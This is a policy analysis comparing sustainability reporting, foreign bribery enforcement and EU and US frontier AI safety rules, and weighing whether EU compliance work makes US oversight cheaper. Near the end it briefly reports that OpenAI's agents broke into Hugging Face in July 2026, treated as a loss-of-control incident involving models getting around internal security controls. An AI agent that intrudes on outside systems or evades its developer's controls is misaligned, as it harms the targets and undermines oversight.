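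Sustainability Online's *Top US companies maintain sustainability reporting despite regulatory and political shifts* (2026) reports that the advisory firm Teneo found 87% of the leading American companies that published sustainability reports in 2025 had already done so again in 2026. Many published later in the year than before, so the final share could be higher. Companies also publicized their reports less, with only 32% issuing a press release, down from 62%.

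Counting reports misses changes in what they contain. Cohn (2026) reported in *Sustainability reports getting fluffier* that companies were including less specific quantitative information. Delmas and colleagues found that 72% of their companies claimed some outside check on their data, but 23% of these named no provider, standard or scope. They also found that 91% had published no climate transition plan, even though 248 had net-zero targets. The EU has now dropped the rule that would have required such plans. The kind of reporting that companies already did has survived best, while transition plans, which few had written voluntarily, remain rare.

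### Investors, California or Brussels?

Delmas and colleagues thought the most plausible reason for the decline was that companies feared scrutiny as climate disclosure became more politically contentious. The Conference Board's figures pointed to weaker investor pressure and the risk of lawsuits over exaggerated environmental claims. Neither explanation depends on the EU's cuts, and most of the 2025 reports came out before lawmakers had agreed on them.

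Some companies probably kept reporting because their investors wanted it. Vanguard, the world's second-largest asset manager, opposed the SEC's repeal, and the investment firms TIAA and Nuveen asked for a simpler rule instead of none, according to Governance & Accountability Institute's *Saying Less, Doing More* (2026). Large companies have more of these investors and get more questions from them, which fits the higher reporting rates among the largest companies in the index.

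California's laws fit the same pattern. According to a briefing on Mondaq, SB 253 requires companies with over $1 billion in revenue that do business in the state to report Scope 1 and 2 emissions from August 2026 and Scope 3 from 2027. SB 261 requires American companies with revenue above $500 million to report on climate-related financial risk. A federal appeals court suspended enforcement of SB 261 in November 2025 but let SB 253 stand. Some companies still filed climate-risk reports voluntarily, apparently under the suspended law, and the Governance & Accountability Institute and the investor network Ceres analysed 154 such reports. Many of these companies had probably finished most of the work by the time the court acted.

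European influence is easiest to see in double materiality, which neither the SEC's rule nor California's laws required. Teneo found that the share of companies that had completed or were completing a double materiality assessment rose from 41% to 51% in a year. Some of this increase could come from companies leaving the sample because they stopped reporting, but if 13 of every 100 left and none of them had done an assessment, the share among the rest would have risen only to 47%. Unless the sample changed in other ways, some companies must have started assessments while the EU was cutting back the law that required them.

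These companies may have begun before they knew who would be exempt. A company that expected to be covered could have hired consultants in 2024 and finished the assessment in 2026. Others are large enough to remain covered. In a survey of legal and sustainability staff by the Governance & Accountability Institute and the law firm Ropes & Gray, 75% named the CSRD among the most pressing reasons for their teams to work more closely together, and the same share named California's laws.

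In a more optimistic survey by the software company Osapiens, 90% of companies no longer covered by the CSRD said they intended to maintain or expand their reporting. But Osapiens sells reporting tools, and companies may not follow through on their intentions. The American figures for 2025 are better evidence, and they suggest that companies under less pressure from investors and regulators stop reporting first.

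California's law better explains American reporting on emissions from 2026 onwards, because it applies now, while the EU will not require an American parent to report on its whole group until 2029. European law seems to have affected how some companies decide what to report, but the evidence here does not show that it kept many American companies reporting after Washington withdrew.

### Would European reports have made the SEC's rule cheaper?

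The SEC's cost estimates are relevant to the rebuilding claim because in 2024 it was adding a domestic rule for companies that already had, or expected, similar duties in Europe. The agency reused those estimates, adjusted for inflation, in its proposal to repeal the rule. The one-off cost of preparing for each main requirement ranged from about $103,000 for climate targets to $527,000 for disclosures in the financial statements. The SEC acknowledged that companies operating abroad might already have systems for tracking climate information. It also acknowledged that companies already making similar disclosures would save less from the repeal, which implies that they would have paid less to comply. But the figures are averages for affected companies, and the SEC gave no separate estimate for those that report in Europe.

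The rule's design also limited what companies could reuse. It made no allowance for companies subject to the CSRD, as Greenberg Traurig's *SEC adopts comprehensive package of climate-related disclosure rules* noted, so a company could not submit its European report instead. It might have been able to use the same emissions data in both reports, but not necessarily the same judgement about what to disclose, because a European finding that a company harms the environment does not settle whether American investors would care. Davis Polk's *Amid storm of controversy, SEC adopts final climate disclosure rules* advised that such findings will generally not be relevant to the American test. The most expensive item, a note in the accounts on the cost of severe weather and carbon offsets, followed the SEC's own accounting rules, so work done for the European report would probably have been little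 help.

Existing reports also gave the SEC an argument for repeal. The agency wrote that it expected the "market-driven flow of information" to continue without the rule. Some opponents had made a similar point about voluntary reporting when the SEC first proposed the rule. Earlier compliance work can make a domestic rule cheaper to follow, but it can also make the rule look unnecessary, as large companies' voluntary privacy promises may have done in Congress.

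### How far the comparison with AI goes

As in the AI Omnibus, EU lawmakers postponed some sustainability duties and removed others. The EU's promises to Washington about these duties are also a closer precedent for a concession on the AI Act than its promise on network fees, because they concerned laws that the EU had already adopted.

But the sustainability rules covered many thousands of companies, most of them European, and each had a reason to complain to its own government. The AI Act's frontier duties fall on a handful of mostly American developers, so far fewer European companies have reason to oppose them. Those duties were also already in effect, whereas the American parent companies that Omnibus I exempted had never had to file a group report.

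Raising the size thresholds did not help the largest companies, and raising the computing threshold would not help the leading AI developers either. Those developers would gain more from changes like the removal of mandatory climate plans and EU-wide liability, which reduced the obligations of even the biggest companies. In AI, the equivalent would be a weaker Code of Practice or a narrower duty to reduce risk. The AI Act would still cover every developer it covers now, and supporters of the persistence claim could still point to a European law in force.

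## Foreign bribery: when the US stops enforcing a law it exported

Congress passed the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA) in 1977, two decades before most other rich countries had a similar law. The Act makes it a crime for American companies to bribe foreign officials to win business. It also requires companies that sell securities in the United States to keep accurate accounts and maintain adequate internal controls, which makes bribes harder to hide. The SEC can bring civil cases against these companies, and the Justice Department prosecutes crimes under the Act.

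Since February 2025 the US has enforced the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act much less. Foreign laws that grew out of the Act still apply to many American companies. These laws were already in operation, and their governments have not weakened them, so bribery is a more favorable case for the persistence claim than sustainability reporting was.

### How the law spread

American companies complained for years that they were losing contracts to rivals who could legally pay bribes. Some European governments even let companies deduct foreign bribes from their taxes. During the 1990s American diplomats pressed other countries to adopt laws like the FCPA, arguing that common rules were good for competition, according to the International Bar Association's *Trump’s ‘America First’ stamp on foreign bribery enforcement*. This led to the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention of 1997, which *Towards Truly Global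 Anticorruption Enforcement* (Kozlov 2026) traced directly to the FCPA. In Bradford's theory, exporters want their domestic rivals to meet a foreign standard, whereas here American companies wanted their foreign rivals to meet the American one.

All OECD members now have comparable laws, according to NYU's *Implications of Pausing FCPA Enforcement* (2025). Under section 7 of the UK Bribery Act 2010, a company commits an offence if someone acting on its behalf pays a bribe to win business for it, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent this. The offence can cover an American company that does part of its business in Britain, even if the bribe was paid in a third country. France's Sapin II law of 2016 requires large companies, including large French subsidiaries of foreign groups, to run a prevention programme even if no one has paid a bribe.

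American, British, French and Brazilian rules all expect companies to check their agents and suppliers, and to check the riskier ones more thoroughly, according to NYU's *A Reflection on the OECD’s Report (Part II)* (2025). An American company with a British business would therefore save little by closing the team that does these checks, because it would still need the team to comply with British law.

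### The pause and the new guidelines

President Trump ordered the pause on February 10, 2025. For 180 days the Justice Department could not open new FCPA cases unless the attorney general made an exception, and it had to review all existing ones. In the order, published in the Federal Register as *Pausing Foreign Corrupt Practices Act Enforcement* (2025), he argued that unpredictable enforcement against "routine business practices in other nations" harmed American competitiveness and therefore national security.

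The competitiveness argument is weaker because the FCPA also applies to many foreign companies with limited connections to the United States, as NYU pointed out. The law can help honest companies too, by giving them a credible reason to refuse an official who asks for a bribe.

The pause ended early, on June 9, 2025, when the U.S. Department of Justice issued its *Guidelines for Investigations and Enforcement of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA)* (2025). Under the guidelines, prosecutors should give weight to links with drug cartels and other international criminal groups, harm to identifiable American companies, threats to national security, and serious misconduct such as large or carefully hidden bribes. A senior official must approve every new investigation.

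US prosecutors must also consider whether a foreign authority is "willing and able" to prosecute the same conduct. Foreign law can therefore become a reason for the US to enforce less. If a British prosecutor takes over a case that the Justice Department would otherwise have brought, the company remains under oversight, but no second enforcer is there if the British case fails.

The OECD convention may limit how far the United States can retreat from enforcement. It forbids governments to let national economic interest influence bribery investigations, but Trump's order explicitly relied on that interest. The Global Anticorruption Blog's *The Trump Administration’s Enforcement of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act* (2025) suggested that having to explain American policy to the OECD's Working Group on Bribery might restrain the administration. The group can criticise a member but cannot prosecute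 a company. The Justice Department skipped the group's March 2025 meeting, according to Just Security's *A Year Later* (2026).

### What happened to the cases

Richard Nephew, who wrote the Just Security article, coordinated US anti-corruption policy abroad under Biden. He reported that the review ended about half of the department's active FCPA investigations and that the department had cut the number of FCPA prosecutors. Anderson reports in *Making Sense of the Pause, Reset and Emergent Risk in FCPA Enforcement* that the department also released some companies early from settlements and outside monitoring.

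The SEC brought no FCPA cases in 2025, and none in 2026 as of the summer edition of Mondaq's *Global Anti-Corruption Insights* (2026). That edition also reported that the Justice Department was seeking to dismiss some high-profile prosecutions from before Trump's second term.

The department continued some enforcement. In the second half of 2025 it resolved two company cases, indicted a third company and won two trials of individuals, according to the winter edition of Mondaq's *Global Anti-Corruption Insights* (2026). In one of the resolutions, it declined to prosecute the insurer Liberty Mutual, whose Indian subsidiary had paid about $1.47 million in bribes to officials at state-owned banks. In March 2026 it also declined to prosecute Balt, a French medical device maker that had reported its own misconduct and gave up $1.2 million in gains.

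The clearest example of the new priorities came in July 2026, when Scoular, an American company, agreed to pay more than $10 million over bribes that its customs brokers had paid to Mexican officials between 2013 and 2019. According to McBride's *The State Of FCPA Enforcement*, some of the money had reached people linked to cartels, though Scoular's staff did not know this. When McBride wrote that autumn, the department's web page, last updated in July, listed no other corporate enforcement action for 2026.

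For comparison, Corporate Compliance Insights reported that the department brought 37 enforcement actions in 2019, during Trump's first term, its highest annual total. A commenter on Kozlov's post objected to the word "crisis", saying the department had brought more corporate cases in 2025 than in 2015 or 2021. Corporate cases do vary widely from year to year, but that comparison leaves out the SEC, which brought none, and the investigations the department closed.

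Prosecutions of individuals continued into the autumn. Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026* (2026) reported two guilty pleas that month, one from a sales manager whom prosecutors had charged by 2013 and the other from an executive who had faced a sealed complaint since 2022. It also reported that a judge refused to overturn the August conviction of a former investment banker who had conspired to bribe officials in Ghana.

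These results show that the department still finishes old cases, but they show little about how many new ones it has opened. Bribery investigations take years and usually begin in secret. If the department opened few cases in 2025 and 2026, the drop may not be obvious until the end of the decade.

### Could Europe take over?

On March 20, 2025, a little over a month after Trump's order, prosecutors from Britain, France and Switzerland set up the International Anti-Corruption Prosecutorial Taskforce. The British member is the Serious Fraud Office (SFO), whose *International Anti-Corruption Prosecutorial Taskforce* (2025) contains the founding statement. Under that statement, the taskforce's leaders exchange strategy, and a working group proposes cooperation on particular cases.

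The taskforce does not appear to have brought a case against an American company by late 2026. In *Europe's anti-corruption alliance*, Firth writes that the British and French agencies' best-known joint cases predate the taskforce and concerned Rolls-Royce, Airbus and Thales. Gherson's *Down but not out* reports that in April 2025 the SFO charged a British company, United Insurance Brokers, with failing to prevent bribery. The Balt case reached an American subsidiary and involved French authorities, but the parent company and the hospital doctor it had bribed were both French.

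European prosecutors have far less experience with foreign bribery cases than American prosecutors do. Kozlov counted 320 American enforcement actions between 1977 and 2023, against 71 for Britain, France and Switzerland together and about 75 for the rest of the OECD. OECD figures cited by LexBlog show a smaller gap, with 277 American convictions from 1999 to 2020 and 113 in the three European countries. Those figures may overstate how independently Europe enforces its laws. In *Europe Forms Anti-Corruption Enforcement Team* (2025), Radical Compliance could not recall a major European settlement with a company in which the United States had not taken part.

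Money and jurisdiction explain much of the gap. Kozlov cited an estimate that a single FCPA investigation costs $1.5 million a month, while the British government had recently given the SFO an extra £9.3 million for all its work on corruption. The United States can shift part of the cost to companies by offering lower fines to those that pay for their own internal investigations. Kozlov doubted that companies would cooperate as readily with European agencies, which have less power over them. American prosecutors can reach foreign companies through their share listings or dollar payments, while Britain's powers are narrower, especially over foreign subsidiaries.

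An American retreat gives European prosecutors more room to act. When the US and Britain both had a claim to a case, the rule against punishing the same conduct twice meant they competed over how to divide the case and the penalty, according to Morgan Lewis' *UK and European Taskforce Emerges to Expand Anti-Corruption* (2025). Britain could now pursue more of the conduct itself. But Britain's Serious Fraud Office (SFO) also relied on American intelligence to find cases, and may find fewer without it.

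The EU has since strengthened its law with a new Anti-Corruption Directive, which provides for fines of up to 5% of a company's worldwide turnover and makes companies liable for failures of supervision (A&O Shearman's *One door closes, another opens*, published on Mondaq). Member states must write the directive into national law before it can affect companies. A&O Shearman thought some of them might then take more interest in American companies, but the law firm advises such companies, and its prediction is not evidence of any case.

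Countries whose officials took the bribes can also act. In October 2026 Brazil reached an agreement worth about 69 million reais with a Swiss company over contracts with Brazil's national mint. But such action cannot always replace an American prosecution. A Brazilian court convicted Charles Finkel, a former executive of another Swiss company's Brazilian subsidiary, of bribery-related offences in 2019, and the conviction was overturned on appeal in 2022, according to Morrison Foerster. In October 2026 he pleaded guilty in New York to conspiring to bribe Brazilian officials.

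### What companies did with their compliance teams

If foreign law were restraining American companies, they should have kept most of their anti-bribery staff, checks and reporting channels after February 2025. Nobody appears to have published independent budget or staffing figures that would show whether they did. Law firms have written a great deal about the subject and nearly always advise companies to keep their programmes, but they have a financial interest in that advice because they sell services to support those programmes.

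The best evidence comes from conversations with compliance officers that Nephew described in Just Security. They told him that corruption was a tax on their business, and several pointed out that a later administration could still prosecute bribes paid under this one. He thought companies like theirs might well continue to comply, but warned that companies with serious compliance departments had seldom been the problem. Companies that comply only when they fear being caught are unlikely to attend meetings with a former anti-corruption official, so those he heard from are probably more compliant than American business as a whole.

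He suggested watching how many companies report their own misconduct. A company could keep its compliance team, find a bribe and decide not to tell the Justice Department because it no longer expects the department to find out. Its compliance budget would look the same, but the government would learn less. The 2025 settlements are little help in measuring this, since two of them grew out of disclosures made in earlier years. Balt's disclosure is also hard to interpret, because the department offers companies that come forward a good chance of avoiding prosecution.

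### A law that outlasts a president

The compliance officers' point about later prosecutions rests on US law, not foreign law. Trump's order paused enforcement of the FCPA but could not repeal it, so bribing a foreign official remained a crime during the pause. Prosecutors have five years to bring charges for bribery and six for criminal violations of the accounting rules, according to Baker Botts' *Takeaways from the Pause on Foreign Corrupt Practices Act Enforcement*. The law firm Proskauer noted that the five-year period can stop running for up to three years while the Justice Department seeks evidence abroad.

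Suppose an American company paid a bribe on March 1, 2025, during the pause. Prosecutors would have until March 1, 2030, to charge it with bribery, more than 13 months after the next president takes office. If they needed evidence from abroad, they might have until 2033. They would have until at least January 2034 to prosecute a bribe paid in the last month of Trump's term.

The threat of prosecution by a later administration is limited, because that administration may share Trump's policy or have more urgent cases. It would also have to rebuild a team of prosecutors, and witnesses' memories would have faded. A presidential pardon could end the risk for its recipient. Still, a board that approves a bribe in 2026 cannot know who will run the Justice Department in 2030, which is a good reason for caution even if no European prosecutor takes an interest.

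A hypothetical company expects a $200 million penalty if prosecutors catch it paying a bribe. Before the pause, it put the chance of an American penalty at 10% and of a European one at 1%, for an expected cost of $22 million. The pause lowers the American chance to 4%, nearly all of it after 2029, and the expected cost to $10 million. The dormant American statute still accounts for $8 million of that and European law for only $2 million, yet an observer who saw the company keep its compliance team might credit European law.

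Companies have other domestic reasons to comply. California's attorney general said he intended to prosecute foreign bribery under state law, and Manhattan's district attorney was considering what his office could do, according to King & Spalding's *Anti-Bribery and Anti-Corruption Enforcement in the US, UK and Europe Post-FCPA Pause*.

| Reason to keep complying | Foreign bribery | Frontier AI |
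|---|---|---|
| Federal statute that a later administration can enforce | Yes, the FCPA | No general AI safety statute |
| Foreign law | British, French and other bribery laws | The EU AI Act |
| State law | Possible prosecutions in California and New York | Frontier AI laws in California and New York |
| The company's own interest | Bribes are costly and hard to control | Developers want their models to work safely |

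For AI developers, the federal part of this protection is missing. Federal law has not required them to share safety test results since Biden's order ended, so the next administration could not prosecute a developer for withholding its results in 2026. Congress could pass such a requirement in 2029, but the Constitution forbids it to punish earlier conduct as a crime. General laws on fraud, hacking and consumer deception still apply, with their own limitation periods. The government could use them against a developer that lied about its tests, but probably not against one that ran fewer tests.

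Anti-bribery programmes may therefore survive the American retreat better than AI safety testing would, even if European enforcement were equally strong in both fields. European enforcement may be stronger in AI, because the AI Office supervises a few known developers and does not have to uncover secret payments abroad. But if the Office did little, developers would have no dormant federal safety law to worry about.

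## Does work done for Brussels make US oversight cheaper to rebuild?

The United States has no dormant AI safety statute to revive, so a government that wanted binding oversight of frontier developers would have to pass a new law and build an agency to administer it. The rebuilding claim is that developers' work for the EU would make this cheaper. By late 2026 there were enough American texts to test that claim. California, New York and Illinois had enacted frontier AI laws, and two members of the House of Representatives, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, had published one federal draft and introduced a second. These texts overlap with the EU's Code of Practice enough to save developers money, but the overlap would save an American regulator much less.

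### Four shared duties

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, compared nine frameworks for frontier AI. Six were state bills, some of which failed. The others were the Code's Safety and Security chapter, the commitments AI companies made at the May 2024 Seoul summit, and a proposal by Anthropic. All nine call for a developer to write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, and assess and reduce the risks of its models.

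The EU and state rules differ more on which models and harms they cover. The EU's strictest duties start at 10^25 training operations, while the main state laws start at 10^26 and reserve their heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Most American bills define a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The EU also counts serious damage to infrastructure, fundamental rights and the environment, and its Code covers large-scale manipulation, which the state bills leave out.

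Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted only three models above 10^26 operations in May 2026, from xAI and OpenAI, and about fifteen more above the EU's threshold. It concluded that the state laws would in practice cover only those two companies. The true number is probably higher, because Anthropic has written a compliance framework for the California and New York laws, and outside estimates can easily miss a model whose developer does not disclose how much computing it used.

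The EU's wider scope supports the claim that work done for Brussels makes US oversight cheaper to rebuild, because a developer that follows the Code has usually already studied the dangers an American law would cover. But rules under similar headings can impose different duties. The state laws mostly require a company to disclose its own safety plan and follow it. New York's legislators removed a rule against releasing models that pose too high a risk, whereas a developer following the Code may proceed only if it judges the risk acceptable.

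CSIS doubted that these shared duties came from Brussels. Biden's Executive Order 14110 was the first internationally influential text on governing frontier AI, and its computing threshold became a reference point for both the state bills and the EU's negotiators. Some people were also involved on both sides of the Atlantic. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047, a stricter California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and then chaired a working group on the EU Code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford vice-chaired another of the Code's groups and co-wrote the expert report behind California's later law.

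CSIS had a reason to play down European influence, since it was urging an administration hostile to EU rules to adopt these duties, but the dates and names support its account. The rebuilding claim can still be true, because it depends on developers having done the work, not on who first proposed it. But the EU is not responsible for all of the overlap.

### From California to the FRONTIER Act

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report on each new model, and report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act requires identical frameworks and model reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed the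 final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

The federal proposals borrow from these laws. In June, Obernolte and Trahan released the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) as a discussion draft. The 269-page draft also covered the workforce, cybersecurity and research, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). In July they introduced a bill on frontier AI alone, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party.

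The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies its main duties to "large" developers, those that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development and earned more than $50 million over the previous three years. "Very large" developers, which have spent at least $10 billion and earned more than $5 billion, must also hire an independent verification organisation, a private assessor licensed by the government, to judge whether their safety measures are adequate.

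The table compares the American duties with the work a developer already does to follow the Code's Safety and Security chapter. The middle column gives only some examples.

| American duty | Where it appears | For a developer that follows the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Write and follow a safety framework | SB 53, RAISE, both federal texts | Already met, with small changes |
| Assess and reduce catastrophic risks | SB 53, RAISE, both federal texts | Already met |
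| Publish the framework | SB 53, RAISE, both federal texts | Partly met, since only the AI Office must receive the full text |
| Publish a report on each new model | SB 53, RAISE, FRONTIER Act | Partly met, since the Code's Model Report is confidential |
| Report serious incidents | SB 53, RAISE, both federal texts | Partly met, since deadlines and definitions differ |
| Report every three months on risks from internal use | SB 53, FRONTIER Act | Partly met, since the Code's main report is tied to the European launch |
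| Protect whistleblowers | SB 53 | Partly met, since the Code gives only basic examples |
| Register with the government and pay fees | RAISE, FRONTIER Act | New |
| Have an outsider audit whether the company follows its framework | FRONTIER Act | New |
| Submit to continuing assessment by a licensed organisation | Both federal texts | New |
| Obey an emergency order to stop using a model | FRONTIER Act | New |

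The "partly met" duties should take little extra work to finish. A developer that has written a Model Report for Brussels can produce a public version by removing trade secrets and security details. Incident reporting needs more adjustment. A company following the Code has between two and fifteen days to report, depending on the harm, while RAISE and the FRONTIER Act allow 72 hours. The same staff could detect and investigate incidents for both regulators, but they would have to apply a second definition and decide sooner whether to report.

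The definition of a reportable incident can matter more than the reporting deadline. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face fell outside California's disclosure rules, according to a Politico report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The FRONTIER Act lists loss of control over a model as a reportable incident whether or not anyone is hurt, and it includes a question about whether the model was in internal use. OpenAI would probably have had to report the intrusion under the FRONTIER Act, but whether the AI Act applies to models under test is still disputed.

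The largest new duty under the FRONTIER Act is review by a licensed assessor. The assessor judges the whole company's safety practices at least every six months and sends its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot have the findings softened before the government sees them. Under the Code, a developer normally gives outside evaluators access to its models but still judges the risk itself. It can skip the outside evaluators if a model closely resembles one already shown to be safe or if it cannot find suitable experts.

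The GW Regulatory Studies Center called the June draft's outside assessment more onerous than the EU's approach, which lets manufacturers declare that their own products comply. The Center was comparing the draft with the EU's rules for high-risk systems, not those for frontier models. The Code's outside evaluators make the difference smaller for frontier models, but the conclusion probably still holds because no EU rule makes a developer submit to a licensed assessor who must report on it.

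The assessor's test also differs. Under the Code, the assessor judges whether a risk is acceptable with a margin for error, while under the FRONTIER Act, the assessor judges whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer could reuse its estimates of the danger but would need new work on the benefits, which two honest assessors could value very differently.

### One developer's added cost

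This example uses invented costs, in millions of dollars, for a very large developer in the first year of the FRONTIER Act. The middle column describes a company that already tests its models and publishes a framework by choice, as most leading developers did before the EU required it. The last column adds the work the Code requires.

| Job | Starts from nothing | Has a voluntary programme | Also follows the EU Code |
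|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Tests and risk assessment | 40 | 6 | 2 |
| Public reports on models | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Incident reporting | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Annual compliance audit | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Licensed assessor | 12 | 12 | 10 |
| Registration and fees | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 68 | 28 | 18 |

The developer that follows the Code pays $50 million less than one starting from nothing, a saving of about 74%. Of that saving, $40 million comes from the voluntary programme and only $10 million from the European work. The EU would deserve credit for the full $50 million only if the developer would otherwise have dropped its voluntary tests. The rebuilding claim is therefore strongest where the persistence claim is also true.

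Of the $18 million that remains to be paid, $13 million is for the audit, the assessor and registration, which have no European equivalent. A stricter American law would raise that share.

The saving is also small for companies of this size. To count as very large, a developer must have spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years, or about $3.3 billion a year. On these figures, the new law would cost it about 2% of a year's spending if it started from nothing, and 0.5% if it followed the Code. A company with the bill's minimum revenue of $5 billion over three years earns about $32 million a week. An order stopping all its sales for one week would cost it more than three times what the European work had saved.

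So the cost of paperwork is unlikely to decide whether a frontier developer supports or opposes a federal law. Delays, emergency orders and embarrassing published findings could hurt it much more, and its work for Brussels reduces those risks only if that work makes its models safer.

### OpenAI's proposal to California

OpenAI had itself argued that American regulators should use European compliance. On August 11, 2025, while California's legislature was considering SB 53, the company's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom. In the letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), he said that the EU Code already created requirements similar to many that California was contemplating. He asked the state to treat a developer as compliant if it signed "a parallel regulatory framework" such as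 the Code, or made a safety agreement with a federal agency.

The letter is good evidence that OpenAI, a leading developer, saw the two sets of duties as overlapping. It is weaker evidence that overlap makes a domestic law easier to pass, because OpenAI used the overlap to argue for fewer separate state duties. The proposal would also have required little of companies. A company could have qualified by signing the Code, whether or not it kept its commitments, or by making a voluntary agreement with CAISI, the federal testing centre. OpenAI already had such an agreement.

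California did not accept the idea. Under SB 53, the state may recognise only federal standards as equivalent, and only for incident reporting (Morrison Foerster, 2025). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes similar provisions in New York and Illinois. The law firm Wilson Sonsini found that New York's provision, like California's, covers only incident reporting. Illinois would also accept a federal standard for other duties if it required risk assessments and outside audits that match the state's own.

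An Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), did offer to recognise the EU Code and contained both options from OpenAI's letter. A developer with a safety plan similar to the one the bill described would be "deemed to have complied" if it agreed to be bound by the EU's safety and security requirements or made a suitable agreement with a federal agency.

But under SB 3444, a developer that met the bill's conditions would not have been liable if its model helped to kill or seriously injure 100 people, or caused $1 billion in damage, unless the developer had acted intentionally or recklessly. Developers could therefore have used their commitments to the EU as a defence when American victims sued. Because the bill relied on whatever the EU had adopted, a weaker EU Code would also have automatically lowered the standard in Illinois.

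SB 3444 never reached a vote in the full Senate. Its sponsor filed it in February 2026, and on May 22 the Senate sent it back to the committee that assigns bills, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). In July the governor instead signed SB 315, which requires annual outside audits.

The FRONTIER Act has no clause that accepts compliance with foreign rules. The closest it comes is requiring each framework to explain how the developer incorporates "widely-accepted national, international, and industry approaches". A developer could cite the Code there, and officials writing the detailed rules could borrow from it. The developer would still have to give the US government every report the bill requires.

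### What the government would have to pay for

A developer's testing team can help the company comply with a new American law, but enforcing that law requires an agency with its own staff, legal powers and information.

California's Department of Justice expected to need only eight people and about $2 million a year to administer SB 53, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). That estimate seems to date from an earlier version of the bill, under which companies sent incident reports to the attorney general. It is also for a law based on disclosure, and while eight lawyers, analysts and technicians can read reports and take a company to court, they could not test a frontier model. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York will charge large developers for the cost of its new oversight office.

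The FRONTIER Act would need more staff, even though private assessors would do much of the checking. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, write licensing rules for assessors, and define which changes to a model require a new report. The office would also have to review every report developers submit. The bill includes no money for this work. It lets the Under Secretary charge developers fees, but only to cover the cost of registering them.

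CAISI could supply some of the expertise. It already tests leading developers' models by agreement, and the June draft put its director in charge of licensing assessors. The FRONTIER Act gives that job to the new Under Secretary, who could presumably recruit from CAISI or work with it. But CAISI's experience comes from the US government's own dealings with developers, so a new regulator could draw on it even without the AI Act.

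Work done for Brussels cannot give American officials legal powers, which have to come from Congress. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, sale or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. Breaking an order could cost a company $10 million a day, and people who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. An order could also cover a model used only inside an office in San Francisco, which the AI Act probably does not cover.

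Work done for Brussels could help an American agency most by providing information, since developers have already written the documents it would want. But the agency cannot simply ask the AI Office for them, because Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission to keep the information it collects confidential. The Commission may share it with foreign regulators only under an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. Even then, CAISI might not qualify, because it tests models by agreement and does not regulate anyone.

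Congress could more simply require each developer to send an American agency a copy of whatever it sends to the AI Office. Article 78 limits what European officials may do with a company's documents but does not stop the company from sharing them. The requirement would cost developers almost nothing, so it would be the clearest case of work done for Brussels making US oversight cheaper to rebuild. Neither the state laws nor the FRONTIER Act takes this approach. However, developers might write more guardedly if American prosecutors were going to read their reports, and the agency would receive only the information the AI Office had chosen to request.

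The Code may also help a new regulator by creating work for outside evaluators. The FRONTIER Act depends on having enough qualified assessors, and it calls for Congress's audit office to report on the market for them every year. Organisations that have tested models for signatories of the Code would have relevant experience. But an assessor must prove its independence from the AI industry to get a licence, and an evaluator that had relied on developers' fees might struggle to do that.

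### Would companies fight a new law less?

Supporters of SB 53 argued that its demands were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". But in September 2025 the Office of Senate Floor Analyses listed the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association among the bill's opponents. The association's members include Google and Meta, which had had similar duties under the AI Act since August. The state Assembly still passed the bill by 45 votes to 7.

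OpenAI's position has since moved far from the one in Lehane's letter. It endorsed SB 315 and called it one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. According to The Next Web, OpenAI asked California in August 2026 to strengthen SB 53, including its protections against models that get around a developer's internal security controls.

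We would expect a change like this if the rebuilding claim were true, because after a year of following the Code, OpenAI had less to lose from stricter state rules. But the request also came a few weeks after OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face, when the company badly needed to look responsible. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) suggested another motive, arguing that the cost of staff, monitoring technology and review committees would fall hardest on smaller developers and create a "moat" around established companies.

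If the critic is right, complying with European rules could make large developers favour American regulation, because they would want their domestic rivals to bear costs they have already paid. Bradford explained exporters' support for domestic regulation in the same way. The FRONTIER Act limits this effect by exempting companies from the framework and audit duties if they spend less than $1 billion in three years. A start-up that trained a model above the computing threshold would still have to report on its models and incidents, but few small companies could afford to train one.

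Companies' support also depends on how far a bill goes. CSIS found that modest bills became law while more demanding ones failed. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and placed duties on companies that supply computing power. Newsom vetoed it after strong industry opposition. Legislators removed mandatory outside checks from both SB 53 and RAISE. CSIS thought the final version of SB 53 might have locked in a light approach, because other states then moved towards it.

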